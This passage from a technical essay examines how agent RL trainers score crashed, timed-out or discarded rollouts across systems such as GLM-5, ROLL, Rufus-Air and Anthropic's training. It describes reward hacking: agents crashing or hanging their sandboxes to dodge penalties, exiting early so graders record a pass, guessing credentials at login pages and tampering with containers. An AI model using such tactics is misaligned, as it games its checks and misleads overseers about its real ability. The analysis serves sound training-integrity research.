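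The opposite mistake, counting crashes as failed repairs, could reward sabotage. The paper points out that an ideal injector could write tests that pass at random about 20% of the time, which would earn it the best possible reward and teach the solver nothing. If crashes counted as failures, a bug that crashed the sandbox in four out of five attempts would earn the same reward. Discarding crashes would defeat this trick, because the surviving attempts would all succeed and the injector would get −0.8. The researchers present the random test as a theoretical strategy and doubt that a model unaware of its situation would find it.

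The validity checks create more chances for a fault. They run the tests on the original code, on the buggy code and on the code with weakened tests, and once for each file the bug touches. A bug spread over five files therefore needs about eight runs. If 1% of runs failed at random and there were no retries, about 8% of valid bugs of this size would fail a check and wrongly receive −1.

Training eventually became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish, so the researchers couldn't train it for longer. They suggest several possible causes, including poor settings and the difficulty of long rollouts. They don't mention sandbox faults, which the KAT-Coder team blamed for many of its own collapses, and the paper offers no evidence for or against that explanation here.

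### GLM-5's rule for crashed environments

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives the most explicit rule for crashes. The team trained a 744-billion-parameter model on software repair, command-line tasks and web search. It built more than 10,000 software-repair environments in nine programming languages, and its system ran over a thousand rollouts at once. The model's predecessor, introduced in *GLM-4.5* (2025), had also learned agent tasks from rewards for the final outcome.

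The trainer records why each rollout failed and removes those that failed because of what the team calls "environment collapse". If more than half the rollouts in the group are still valid, it repeats some of them to restore the group to its full size. Otherwise it drops the whole group. The team says that sandboxes are unstable and that scoring their crashes would add noise, because the crashes reflect the environment's faults rather than the model's ability.

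The rule is sound for random host failures. But it applies to every crash that the system records as an environment failure, and the team's reason for it holds only when the crash is unrelated to the model. The description gives no way to tell which crashes are unrelated, so an agent that crashes by filling its own memory may not be penalized.

The half-group threshold has its own effect on what the agent learns. For a group of eight, five rollouts must survive. If crashes strike independently, the trainer drops very few groups at a low crash rate:

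| Crash rate on the task | Groups dropped |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 64% |

A task whose rollouts crash half the time therefore keeps only about a third of its groups. Losing the task does little harm if the cause is a broken container image, since the team should repair or remove the task anyway. But if rollouts crash because the task needs a lot of memory and the agent manages memory badly, the rule removes most of the practice on the tasks where the agent most needs it. The remaining groups also contain no penalty for crashing. Dropping a group is sensible, though, when an outage has ruined most of its rollouts.

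The system separately handles failures of the servers that run the model. Each server regularly signals that it is working. If a server stops signaling or is unhealthy, the system shuts that server down and sends retries to a healthy one. Retrying is much safer here, because an agent's shell commands normally can't affect the machine that generates its text.

The same team also masks mistakes in an earlier stage of training, when the model imitates recorded demonstrations. Imitation makes every token in the loss more likely, so the trainer leaves the erroneous parts of a demonstration out of the loss but keeps them in the context. The model then learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. Masking has a different effect in reinforcement learning. Training on a failed rollout makes its tokens less likely, so masking the rollout keeps the model from learning to avoid the mistake.

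### Rollouts that take too long to finish

GLM-5 also has a discard rule that isn't directly about crashes. Training is asynchronous, with some GPUs generating rollouts while others update the model, so a long rollout may begin with one version of the weights and end several versions later. Learning from old behaviour can destabilise training, so the trainer discards a rollout if the oldest weights that produced it are too far behind the current ones. Wei, Sun and colleagues similarly discard rollouts that are more than eight training steps out of date.

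An agent can influence how long its rollout takes. Suppose the learner completes a step every five minutes, so a rollout becomes too old after 40 minutes. If an agent hangs its shell eight times for 300 seconds each, with the unclosed text that Yan and colleagues describe, it loses 40 minutes and the trainer drops its rollout as out of date. The update then doesn't discourage the hung commands, even though the sandbox never crashed and the log may contain no error.

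Discarding late rollouts therefore removes the penalty for finishing late, just as discarding crashed rollouts removes the penalty for crashing. The effect could be small if few rollouts are late, but neither team reports what share are. A trainer that logs hung commands separately could still penalise them in rollouts that finish in time.

### One rollout per task in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's developers trained it with a single rollout per task instead of a group, so the learner could use each rollout as soon as it ended. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, argues that groups fit asynchronous training badly because finished rollouts must wait for the slowest one, while the weights that generated them become more out of date. In a group of eight, for example, one hung sandbox can hold up seven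 good rollouts.

Without a group, there is no mean to use as the baseline, so a value model estimates the baseline by predicting the eventual reward at each point in the rollout. This is the older PPO design with several changes to make it stable. The researchers first train the value model on a large amount of data. During reinforcement learning, they update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because those layers had caused most of the instability.

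In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. On the AIME 2025 math competition, it reached 97.3%, compared with 93.5% for the improved GRPO. Replacing the value model with the average of the last eight rewards on the same problem gave only 79.8%, so the quality of the baseline matters a great deal.

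Hou and colleagues don't discuss crashed or timed-out rollouts, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 kept GLM-5's exclusion rule. But their method changes the effect of discarding these rollouts and of scoring them as failures.

Discarding is simpler and wastes less data when a value model replaces the group baseline, because the trainer loses only the crashed rollout and has no incomplete group to pad or drop. If half of a task's rollouts crash, the trainer keeps the other half, whereas GLM-5's rule would keep about a third of the task's groups of eight. Crashes still go unpenalized, however, and this is a bigger problem if the value model also learns only from rollouts that didn't crash.

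Scoring a crash as 0 becomes more precise. Instead of giving every token the same advantage, the new method works backwards from the end, and in the mathematics experiments the weight of a surprise at the end shrinks with each earlier token by a factor

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}$$

where $l$ is the length of the rollout. By the first token, the weight has fallen to about $e^{-1/1.5}$, or 51%. Suppose the value model predicts 0.6 throughout a rollout, and then a command crashes the sandbox. The end of that command gets an advantage of −0.6 and the first command about −0.31. The harmless early work still takes some of the blame, but less than the command that caused the crash. The method also skips over the text that tools return, so a long error log before the crash doesn't dilute the signal.

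The value model can also be used to bootstrap after a host failure, as Pardo and colleagues do at time limits. In the same example, the rollout would end with 0.6, the value the model had predicted, so the update would penalise no command.

### Longer rollouts at Kimi and MiniMax

Moonshot AI's Kimi models handle slow rollouts differently. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) introduces a model with about a trillion parameters that learned partly by acting in real and simulated environments. According to an online summary of the recipe, *kimi K2*, the training system uses partial rollouts for long tasks. It pauses an unfinished attempt and continues it in a later round, so the rest of the batch doesn't have to wait.

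Chen and colleagues' system dropped unfinished rollouts, which creates a bias towards quick attempts. Pausing them instead avoids this bias, because a paused attempt eventually gets its score, whether it was slow because the task was hard or because the agent was stuck. But pausing requires keeping the sandbox alive or saving its state between rounds, which gives the host more time to fail. The later part of a paused rollout also comes from newer weights than the start, so a strict age limit would discard many of the attempts that pausing was meant to save.

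The Kimi K2 recipe also penalises output that is too long. This is the opposite of compact filtering, and the Skywork experiments suggest that penalising is safer if the aim is shorter output.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a successor model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context limit of a million tokens. This should make truncation rarer, but it also allows much longer rollouts. If each action had a 0.5% chance of a fault, the rate that Zhou, Hu and colleagues injected, about 63% of 200-action rollouts would have at least one.

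codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, reports that Kimi K3's agent training ran in 51 million microVM sandboxes, and that the code for the system, AgentENV, is public. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a command like the `grep` search that crashed a kernel on DeepSeek's platform would normally bring down only the agent's own microVM. This protects the neighbours and makes it easier to tell which agent was involved.

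At that scale, if sandboxes failed at about 0.3%, the lowest rate that Yan and colleagues estimate for Amazon, there would be roughly 150,000 failures. That is too many to review by hand, so an automatic rule would have to handle nearly all of them.

The Chinese company MiniMax also tried longer limits. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes two versions of a reasoning model, one trained to write up to 40,000 tokens and the other up to 80,000. The second did better on complex mathematics and programming, which fits the experience in *What Broke & Why*. But a longer limit also gives the model more room to reason, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cutting off fewer responses.

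MiniMax's training method, CISPO, keeps every token in the gradient, whereas many methods ignore some tokens whose probability has shifted too much since the model wrote them. In a controlled test, a 32-billion-parameter model learned twice as fast with CISPO as with *DAPO*. GLM-5's agent training masks every token whose probability has shifted too far in either direction. Both rules apply to tokens in rollouts that have already reached the learner, so a trainer can follow either one and still discard every crashed rollout beforehand.

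The rules that these sources state for particular endings are:

| Source | Ending | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Context limit, step limit or 20-minute timeout | Mask |
| Together AI | Tests fail or take more than 5 minutes | Score 0 |
| Wei, Duchenne and colleagues | Malformed output | Score −1 |
| Wei, Sun and colleagues | Repair does not pass all tests | Score −1 |
| Wei, Sun and colleagues | Rollout more than 8 steps out of date | Discard |
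| *GLM-5* | Environment crash | Discard, then pad or drop the group |
| *GLM-5* | Rollout too far out of date | Discard |
| *GLM-5* | Model server fails | Retry on a healthy server |
| *kimi K2* | Long task still unfinished | Pause and continue later |
| *kimi K2* | Output too long | Penalise |

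## How other open training systems treat failed rollouts

Open training systems differ in how much they do to recover a failed rollout. ROLL and Rufus-Air mostly keep it out of the update, Sandman runs the task again, and Belayer and DeepSeek's DSec resume from a saved state. When recovery fails, the trainer still has to pass something to the learner. If the team has no rule for that case, what gets passed depends on how its training code handles errors.

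### Placeholders and dropped groups in ROLL

ROLL is an open training framework from Alibaba. *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, describes how the team used ROLL to train agents on command-line tasks and includes code for a masking rule and a filtering rule.

The masking rule covers failures that the team treats as unrecoverable: the environment doesn't initialise, the sandbox is unavailable, a reset fails or the reward calculation fails. The trainer replaces each of these rollouts with a placeholder whose reward, advantage and loss mask are all 0. The placeholder adds nothing to the loss, but its reward of 0 may still lower the group's mean. The published code doesn't include the calculation of the mean, so the rule could amount to either masking or discarding.

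An agent can't cause a failed initialisation, but it might make its sandbox unavailable by killing a process the sandbox depends on, or break the reward calculation by leaving a file that crashes the grader. The rule also excuses these failures.

The filtering rule covers recoverable errors such as tool timeouts. The code drops the whole group if any rollout carries a flag, although the team describes the rule as dropping the affected sample. Dropping whole groups discards much more data. If 5% of rollouts time out, the code would drop 34% of groups of eight. If 25% time out, it would drop 90% of groups, whereas GLM-5's rule would drop only 11%.

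Before dropping a group, the code checks what share of all groups it has dropped so far, and keeps the group if that share has reached 50%. Without this cap, an outage that caused a timeout in every group would leave the learner with nothing to train on. If such an outage happened at the very start of training, the cap would limit the loss to every second group.

The cap protects less as a run goes on, because the code counts dropped groups from the start of the run. Suppose ROLL has processed 10,000 groups and dropped 500 of them when an outage begins. It would drop about 9,000 more in a row before the overall share reached 50%. A share computed over only the last few hundred groups would reach 50% much sooner.

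Once the cap applies, the code leaves the timed-out rollout's reward and loss mask unchanged. Unfinished work usually fails its tests, so the timeout would usually count as a failure in training. The trainer may therefore ignore one timeout and penalise an identical one later, depending on how many groups it has already dropped.

Agents cause some of these timeouts themselves. The team lists timeouts among its agents' common failures and attributes them to the agents' poor sense of how long commands take. Dropping the groups in which this happens removes the training signal that would help agents judge this better. The team does penalise agents for getting stuck in retry loops, but that penalty has no effect in a dropped group.

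The team also breaks some environments on purpose so that agents learn to diagnose and repair them. The filter has to ignore these planned faults, or it will remove that practice.

According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the team trains on successful rollouts only at first and adds failures later. In the early phase, the trainer can leave out every crash and still train the model to avoid crashing. If every success has the same positive weight, there is no baseline, and the expected update is $\nabla(PJ)$, the same as when crashes score 0. Training would therefore favour the safe method in the earlier two-method example. Leaving out crashes becomes a problem only when the trainer starts comparing surviving rollouts with one another.

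### Spare rollouts in RollArt

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built partly at Alibaba, that can start more rollouts than it needs and stop the rest once it has enough, as Chen and colleagues' system does. A rollout stuck in a broken sandbox then doesn't delay the others, and the learner never receives it.

In a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, 7 of 60 iterations had long failures during environment start-up. After the team added a cache for container images, more than 99.99% of start-ups succeeded. Leaving out the remaining start-up failures does not harm the agent's learning.

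But a trainer that stops collecting rollouts early also discards some that are merely slow. In a test on mathematics tasks, starting 36 groups of 12 rollouts instead of 32 groups of 8 made the rollout stage 1.62 times as fast. If the trainer still needed only 256 rollouts, it discarded 41% of the 432 it started.

Keeping only the first rollouts to finish could hurt most on hard tasks. Suppose twelve agents attempt a difficult bug. Eight submit wrong patches after twenty minutes, and four work for an hour and fix it. A trainer that takes the first eight rollouts to finish gets eight zeros and no update, and loses the four successes. Gao and colleagues measured how much time the spare rollouts saved, which doesn't show how often slower successes are lost this way.

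### Aborted rollouts in Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that trains a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, one of which trains it to work in a command line and repair software. That stage handles a runtime error differently depending on how far the command got.

If the error proves that the command never started, the system sends it again. If the command may have started, the system instead gives the agent an error message and lets it choose the next step, because repeating the command could, for example, add the same line to a file twice. If the error ends the rollout, the system records the reason, using labels that distinguish execution failures from finished tasks, exhausted budgets and context overflows.

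Rollouts that end because a sandbox didn't boot, the grader timed out or a connection dropped get the status ABORTED. The trainer discards them before it computes the group's advantages, because the team considers these failures unrelated to the policy. Rollouts whose tests ran and failed keep their reward of 0.

That is true of boot failures but doubtful for grader timeouts, since a patch with an infinite loop can hang the tests. Together AI scores tests that time out as 0, which penalises such a patch but also a good patch on a slow machine. Rerunning the tests on another machine would help distinguish the two cases. If the known correct patch finishes in time there and the agent's patch hangs again, the agent's patch probably caused the timeout.

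Agents can probably also cause dropped connections. Each rollout runs in its own microVM, which makes it less likely that another agent caused a mid-rollout crash and more likely that the agent's own commands did. Commands reach the sandbox through a small program inside the microVM, and if an agent killed that program, the trainer would presumably detect only a dropped connection.

The stage raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%. Since this compares the model before and after the whole stage, it doesn't show whether discarding aborted rollouts helped.

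Chang and colleagues treat early endings differently in other stages. They mask truncated responses when training reasoning and single-response coding. During the coding stage, they also doubled the length limit to 128,000 tokens because more truncation meant less of each batch contributed to the update. In the web-search stage, a rollout that uses up its budget without giving an answer receives a reward of −0.1.

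That penalty stays small because the search stage subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If one of 16 rollouts runs out of budget and the rest score 0, its advantage is about −0.09, compared with −3.87 for a lone crashed rollout in *Explore More, Drift Less*. In a paired experiment on this stage, the version without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation. The team attributes this to noise in the rewards.

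### Retrying lost attempts

Yan and colleagues, also at Amazon, built Sandman, the sandbox service used for the 122 training runs mentioned earlier. When the trainer recognises that the infrastructure caused a failure, it retries. If retrying produces no verdict, the trainer samples another rollout, so the learner never receives an incomplete rollout or a zero for such a failure.

The team grouped the runs into four campaigns. For three of them, the logs show how often attempts failed and how often a retry failed too:

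| Campaign | Runs | Attempts | Attempts that failed | Retries that failed | Requests lost after a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 81,102 | 0.27% | 9% | 0.02% |
| B | 16 | 42,409 | 3.0% | 13% | 0.35% |
| C | 35 | 453,155 | 8.8% | 54% | at most 3.3% |

Retries failed far more often than first attempts, because the outage that caused the first failure was usually still going on. In campaign C, about 6% of first attempts failed. If retries had failed at that rate, the loss would have been about 0.4% instead of the actual 3.3%. The current version of Sandman can resend a refused request up to 30 times, with pauses between tries, which gives short outages time to end.

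In campaign D, 69.5% of attempts obtained a sandbox. Outages hit 12 of its 39 runs, and every retry counted as a new attempt, which made the rate look worse. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts obtained a sandbox.

Agents also appear to have caused almost none of the failures recorded in Campaign C's log. Of 40,039 failures, 39,834 were refused requests for a new sandbox, 203 were sandboxes that weren't ready in time, one was a sandbox that its host machine evicted, and one was a sandbox that stopped responding. Retrying failures like these hardly reduces the pressure on agents to avoid crashes. General Reasoning's audits of Avalon-M1, by contrast, found agents ending their own sessions, so Amazon's numbers may not apply to other tasks. The log also leaves out sandbox failures that nobody recognised as such.

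Failures that the system doesn't recognise still produce false scores of zero. In one experiment, the system reused a faulty grading sandbox three times, which led to four false zeros. The team also tested the known correct patches for 500 tasks under different conditions. Fifteen patches passed under some conditions but failed under others, usually because the grader had no internet access.

Testing tasks before training catches some of these problems. Yan and colleagues check that the known correct patch passes and that an empty patch fails, and the ROLL team has similar checks. But cleaner grading doesn't guarantee a better agent. In six paired training runs, a version that used these checks, reused grading sandboxes and added access controls scored an average of 2.3 percentage points lower than the version without these changes. The two versions also trained on slightly different tasks,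 so the cause of the drop is unclear.

A rollout that runs out of memory is harder to retry, because the same limit may cause the same crash. Giving the retry more memory can solve this, but then an agent that wastes memory isn't penalized for it. Running the known correct patch is again a useful test. Among 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks, Yan and colleagues found 22 whose correct patches ran out of memory at 8 GiB and passed at 16 GiB. The limit was too low for those tasks, so it is fair to retry them with more memory. If the correct patch runs within the limit and only the agent's attempt exceeds it, the agent probably used too much memory, and a retry with a higher limit would hide that.

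*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open sandbox service that works with any trainer. If a connection fails, the service's client retries, waiting longer each time. If a command runs too long, the service kills it and every process it started. The service is not involved in setting rewards, so the trainer has to handle any failure that persists after the retries.

Orchard can also run on spot instances, spare cloud machines that the provider may take back at short notice. The team estimates that running 128 sandboxes for 240 hours would cost $673 on spot instances, compared with $3,362 at regular prices. However, spot instances lead to more interrupted rollouts, which the agents did nothing to cause.

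### Resuming from a saved state

Restarting rollouts after every host failure wastes time and leaves relatively fewer long rollouts to train on, since long rollouts are more likely to be interrupted. Resuming avoids this because the agent keeps the work it has already done.

Zhou and colleagues designed Belayer to resume crashed rollouts from a saved state. While the model writes its next response, Belayer can save the sandbox's files and running processes along with the conversation up to that point. After a crash, it restores them to the same moment, and the model writes its next action afresh. If there is no saved state yet, the rollout restarts from the beginning. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, restarting from scratch lengthened the rollout stage by 48.7% on average, compared with 1.5% for restoring saved states.

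To test recovery, the researchers stopped containers at random moments in 593 trials. Belayer restored a saved state in 530 of them and restarted the other 63. After the remaining actions ran, every container matched one that had never failed.

These trials used scripted actions and externally caused crashes. Belayer restores the sandbox after any container crash, so when an agent crashes its own sandbox, the command that caused the crash is dropped from the record. The restored state may also contain the cause of the crash, such as a process the agent had already started that was steadily filling the memory, and the sandbox could then crash again.

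A trainer therefore needs a limit on how many times it restores the same rollout and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit. Zhou and colleagues specify how to recover the sandbox but not what reward to give if recovery keeps failing. If a rollout crashes several times at the same point, scoring it as a failure would make sense, because random host failures rarely repeat at the same point.

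DeepSeek's DSec resumes rollouts after a different kind of interruption. The company's cluster often stops a training job to give its GPUs to another. Huang and colleagues report that the training framework then pauses all the job's sandboxes, which frees most of their memory but keeps their state. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it.

The program that runs the agent's loop used to run inside the GPU training job, so it stopped when the job stopped. To recover, the framework had to go through a log of past commands and reuse their recorded results. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program has run outside the training job, so a restarted job can reconnect to it.

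Resuming is the right choice here because the agent didn't cause the interruption and has no mistake to learn from. The training framework computes the rewards, so it has to determine what the learner receives if a paused sandbox is lost.

### What the training code does by default

Most training code is in Python, where a sandbox failure usually raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless other code catches it. The code that catches it determines what goes into the batch. ROLL's handler marks the rollout as masked and sets its reward and loss mask to 0. Rufus-Air's trainer gives the rollout the status ABORTED and removes it. Masters and colleagues found that in Prime Intellect's verifiers library, an error in the reward function becomes a reward of 0.0 that counts in the group's mean.

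In the example of the risky and the safe method, scoring crashes as 0 favours the safe method, while masking or discarding them favours the risky one. Two teams could therefore publish the same algorithm, rewards and settings, and still train their agents towards opposite methods because their frameworks handle exceptions differently.

Papers often leave out how failed rollouts are treated because nobody on the team made that choice. A methods section describes the reward function and the loss, which the researchers picked, while the error handler usually comes with the framework. For example, Belayer extends Slime, an open framework from the group that released GLM-4.5. Belayer's design doesn't specify a reward for a rollout it can't recover, so the surrounding code determines how that rollout is treated. Rufus-Air also builds on Slime but states its own rule, so using the same framework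 doesn't guarantee the same treatment.

A default reward of 0 also favours errors wherever other outcomes score below 0, as in self-play SWE-RL. In Rufus-Air's search stage, an error that defaulted to 0 would score higher than running out of budget on a hopeless search. Its last stage uses a separate model to score chat responses, and even the preferred responses in the dataset that supplied the prompts scored −4.23 on average. If the scoring model crashed and the code filled in a 0, training would probably reinforce the response as if it were unusually good.

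The default also affects whether the team notices a problem. If crashed rollouts score 0, an outage causes a sudden drop in the average reward. If the trainer discards them, the average may hardly move, and the only sign may be smaller groups or a longer wait for each batch.

A team can find out how its code treats crashed rollouts by killing a sandbox in a small test run and checking what reaches the learner: the rollout's status, reward and loss mask, and the group's mean. It should repeat the test with the sandbox killed during start-up, in the middle of a command and during grading, because different parts of the code may catch the error at each stage.

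## What closed developers have disclosed

Closed developers publish neither their model weights nor their training recipes, so outsiders can't kill a sandbox to see what reaches the training algorithm and must rely on what the companies disclose. Companies describe how they handle failed attempts in their own training, in the fine-tuning services they sell and in the tests they run on finished models. Only the rules for a company's own training would show whether that training pressures its agents to avoid crashes.

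### The developer's own training

Cursor has published one such rule, which is to score Composer's broken tool calls as negative instead of discarding them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, summarizes the training process in less than one of its approximately 200 pages. The summary covers the data sources, the company's web crawler and the aim of training an assistant that follows Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. It doesn't include the reward function, the training algorithm or any rule for failed rollouts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports no meaningful differences in the summary for the next version. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary of the earlier Mythos 5, lists training data and methods among the undisclosed details.

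The card's review of training data is more informative because it describes environments that went wrong. In some tasks, Claude operated a computer through its screen and reached a login page without having been given a valid password in the prompt. These tasks rewarded guessing common passwords or creating new access keys to get past the page.

A missing password is a fault in the environment, but unlike a dead container, it raises no error for the trainer to catch, so the rollout ends normally and gets a score. Suppose eight agents reach the login page. Seven stop and score 0, and one guesses the password and scores 1. If the baseline is the group's mean, the guess has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.125. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify a baseline, but any policy gradient would favour the guess. When Anthropic later tested its models on login pages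 in other containers, all of them tried to guess credentials in every attempt.

Anthropic then audited every environment of this type. About half rewarded hacking or made it possible, and the company removed those from future runs until it can improve them. Removing a faulty task is safer than discarding failed rollouts, because it drops every attempt at the task, good or bad, so the agent can't influence which attempts count. But it only works for faults that recur on the same task, not for random ones such as a host machine crash. The removal also applies only to later runs, so it doesn't show what the trainer did with the rollouts that Mythos 5.1 had already produced in those environments.

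During training, Anthropic also saw models search for answer files and tamper with their containers' infrastructure. Such tampering could end a rollout, as it did for some agents in General Reasoning's Avalon-M1 run. The review doesn't report how many rollouts ended this way or their scores.

### An early exit that counted as a pass

Anthropic has disclosed one case in which its graders counted an early exit as a pass. In November 2025 it published a study of reward hacking that used coding environments from its own training. A program returns an exit code when it ends, and a code of 0 means no error. In some of these environments, a solution could exit with code 0 before the tests had finished, and the grader would record a success.

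The sandbox stays healthy throughout, so this isn't a crash, but the earlier derivation still applies. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent's program lets the tests finish, and $J$ the mean reward when it does. If quitting early earns 1, the expected reward is $PJ + (1-P)$, and the expected update becomes

$$P\,\nabla J - (1-J)\,\nabla P$$

The minus sign means that training pushes the agent towards quitting, most strongly on the hardest tasks. If honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, $\nabla P$ has a factor of −0.95, whereas the factor would be +0.05 if quitting early earned 0. Keeping every rollout that ends early in the update therefore helps only if the grader scores those rollouts correctly. A grader that checked for a result from each test, instead of relying on the exit code, would have caught this trick.

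The study shows that a rollout that ends early can receive the maximum score in a real training environment, so discarding it and scoring it as a failure are not the only possibilities. The study doesn't establish how Anthropic scores a rollout whose container crashes.

### Rates measured during training

Anthropic publishes measurements of cheating during training, and the same kind of measurement would help with crashes. It sampled episodes at every step of Mythos 5.1's training and had another Claude model judge whether they contained cheating, such as obtaining hidden tests. On a large family of coding environments, about 0.06% of episodes contained cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12 to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, the judge flagged 20 to 28% of episodes, depending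 on the model.

The review gives no comparable figure for crashes, although they should be easier to count than cheats, because a crashed container usually leaves an error in the log and recognising a cheat takes judgment.

Crash handling could also affect the cheating figures. If an agent breaks its container while looking for hidden tests, and the trainer discards that episode before the sample is drawn from the training data, the figures omit the attempt. Anthropic's description of the sampling doesn't cover this case.

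### Fine-tuning services

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a fine-tuning service in which the customer supplies tasks and a grader, and OpenAI runs the training. OpenAI is winding the service down and has closed it to new users.

According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a response gets 0 if the customer's Python grader raises an exception or returns an invalid number. It also gets 0 by default if a grading model returns something other than a number.

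An error therefore gets the lowest possible score on a scale from 0 to 1. But customers can choose another range for a grading model. On a scale from −1 to 1, an answer that the grader can't score gets 0, which is higher than the score for a bad answer. Customers can also combine several graders in a formula, such as one that subtracts a penalty for padding from a score for accuracy. If the same default applies inside the formula, a response that causes an error in the padding grader avoids the penalty.

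OpenAI counts these errors by cause, with separate counts for outages and network failures on its own side, bugs in the customer's grader, and responses that the grader can't parse. If too many errors come from the customer's grading code, the job fails and OpenAI shows the customer a sample of the error messages. OpenAI's interface for testing a grader also flags server errors and errors in the grading code separately. Neither guide specifies the reward after a server error.

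The counters matter because an outage can barely change the average reward. In OpenAI's sample log, the mean reward for one training step is 0.42. If an outage turned a random 5% of those grades into zeros, the mean would fall to 0.40. A customer could easily miss that drop because the mean can vary widely between steps, but a counter for server errors would show the outage.

Amazon sells a service on its SageMaker platform that trains agents over many turns, so a tool can fail halfway through a task. The customer's agent runs on infrastructure the customer chooses and reports its own reward to the trainer. Amazon's guide tells customers to clean up after every episode, including those that crash, so that nothing left behind affects the next one. It gives no rule for scoring crashed episodes, so customers have to decide this in their own code.

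The guide's sample reward scores an answer from 0 to 1 by the share of its fields that are correct, and gives −0.1 to a rollout without a readable answer. If the customer's tool server crashes and the agent stops without answering, the rollout scores lower than one that got every field wrong. If the customer's error handler reports 0 instead, a crashed rollout scores higher than one that ran out of turns.

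Amazon also advises customers to track separately how often agents finish and how often they are right, which amounts to tracking $P$ and $J$ separately. It warns that the model still learns from responses cut off at the token limit, even though those responses miss the reward they might have earned by finishing. If more than 5% of rollouts reach the limit, Amazon recommends raising it.

These rules are weak evidence of how either company trains its own agents. OpenAI's service supports only single-turn responses, according to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, so customers can't use it to train an agent that works in a sandbox. The grader can fail, but only after the model has finished its answer, and there is no container that could crash. A commercial service also has to handle its customers' bugs. OpenAI tries not to fail a whole job unless an error is very serious,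 and recording a 0 when grading fails lets the job continue.

Some of Amazon's research teams have published their own rules for crashed or errored rollouts, which can be compared with the company's commercial guide. Sandman's trainer retries these rollouts, and Rufus-Air's discards them. The SageMaker guide leaves the choice to the customer, so a reader could not have inferred either team's rule from it.

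### Rules for evaluations

Evaluation rules are often clearer, since a published score needs a definition. Epoch AI reports results for DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 software tasks (distinct from Together AI's model of the same name). An agent that runs out of time or exceeds its context limit fails the attempt. The score excludes attempts that end in infrastructure or model provider errors.

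Each configuration attempts every task four times, for a total of 452 attempts. Suppose 200 attempts pass and 22 end in infrastructure errors. Excluding the errors, the score is 200 out of 430, or 46.5%. If the errors counted as failures, it would be 44.2%.

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* measured how much the sandbox affects agentic coding scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict resource limits to 2.1% with limits three times as high and 0.5% with no limits. Scores differed by up to 6 percentage points between the setups with the least and most resources.

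The error rate fell by 5.3 points, so the attempts that no longer crashed can't explain the full 6-point difference, even if they all passed. Some of the rest may be chance, but the extra memory and processing power probably also helped agents whose attempts would not have crashed. For the same reason, container resource limits in training can affect which methods an agent learns even when few rollouts crash.

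Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. The remaining errors are mostly model refusals and outputs that exceed the token limit. This suggests that when the sandbox has enough resources, most remaining errors come from the model, and it would be a mistake to excuse them as infrastructure failures.

Anthropic has studied how often containers fail and why, but it measured this in evaluations, which don't change the model. We therefore can't tell from these measurements how it handles such failures in training, where excluding a crash affects what the agent learns as well as its score. A company could sensibly exclude infrastructure errors from its tests and still penalise agents for some of the same errors in training, because it has more reason to worry there about the agent's habits.

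If a trainer discards crashed rollouts and the agent learns to crash when it is about to fail, a benchmark that also excludes crashes will report an inflated success rate. The company may then take that rate as confirmation that training went well. Counting timeouts as failures, as the DeepSWE benchmark does, protects against agents that hang, but not against an agent that brings down its container in a way that looks like a hardware fault.

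### Why a company might not publish its rule

Competition is one likely reason closed developers don't disclose more. Anthropic asked a Claude model to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. In its instructions, Anthropic said it preferred to be as transparent as possible, except about competitively sensitive information, details that might help people misuse the model, and claims it couldn't support.

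It is unclear whether closed developers consider crash handling competitively sensitive. The rule alone would hardly help a rival, since the GLM-5 team and Amazon's researchers have already published theirs. A list of sandbox repairs could be more valuable commercially, because repairs like the KAT-Coder team's can make training much more stable. Disclosing a high crash rate would also be embarrassing.

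It seems at least as likely that nobody considers the rule important enough to publish. Anthropic's card mostly covers what the finished model can do and how it behaves. Error handling seems like a minor implementation detail by comparison, and it is often left at the framework's default.

A developer may also have no single rule for crashed rollouts. Anthropic found that it hadn't rechecked its older computer-use environments after improving its quality checks, so the training mix included environments that had passed different standards. Those environments may also handle errors differently. If so, an accurate answer would be a list of rules, which someone would first have to compile from the environments.

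All of this evidence concerns Anthropic, so it doesn't establish how OpenAI or Google handle these rollouts in their in-house training. Their rules could be different, and so could their reasons for not disclosing any of them.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure could fit on a page. For each way a rollout can end, it would state the reward, whether the rollout counts in the baseline and the loss, and what the trainer does when retries run out. The endings to cover are a sandbox that never starts, a tool that times out, exhausted memory, a lost host, a broken grader and a step limit. A statement that the company "filters failed episodes" would not be enough, because it could mean masking or discarding and doesn't distinguish an agent's own crash from a host's.

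Readers also need to know what share of rollouts each rule affects. A rule that affects 2% of rollouts matters far more if the agents killed their own containers than if the sandboxes never started.

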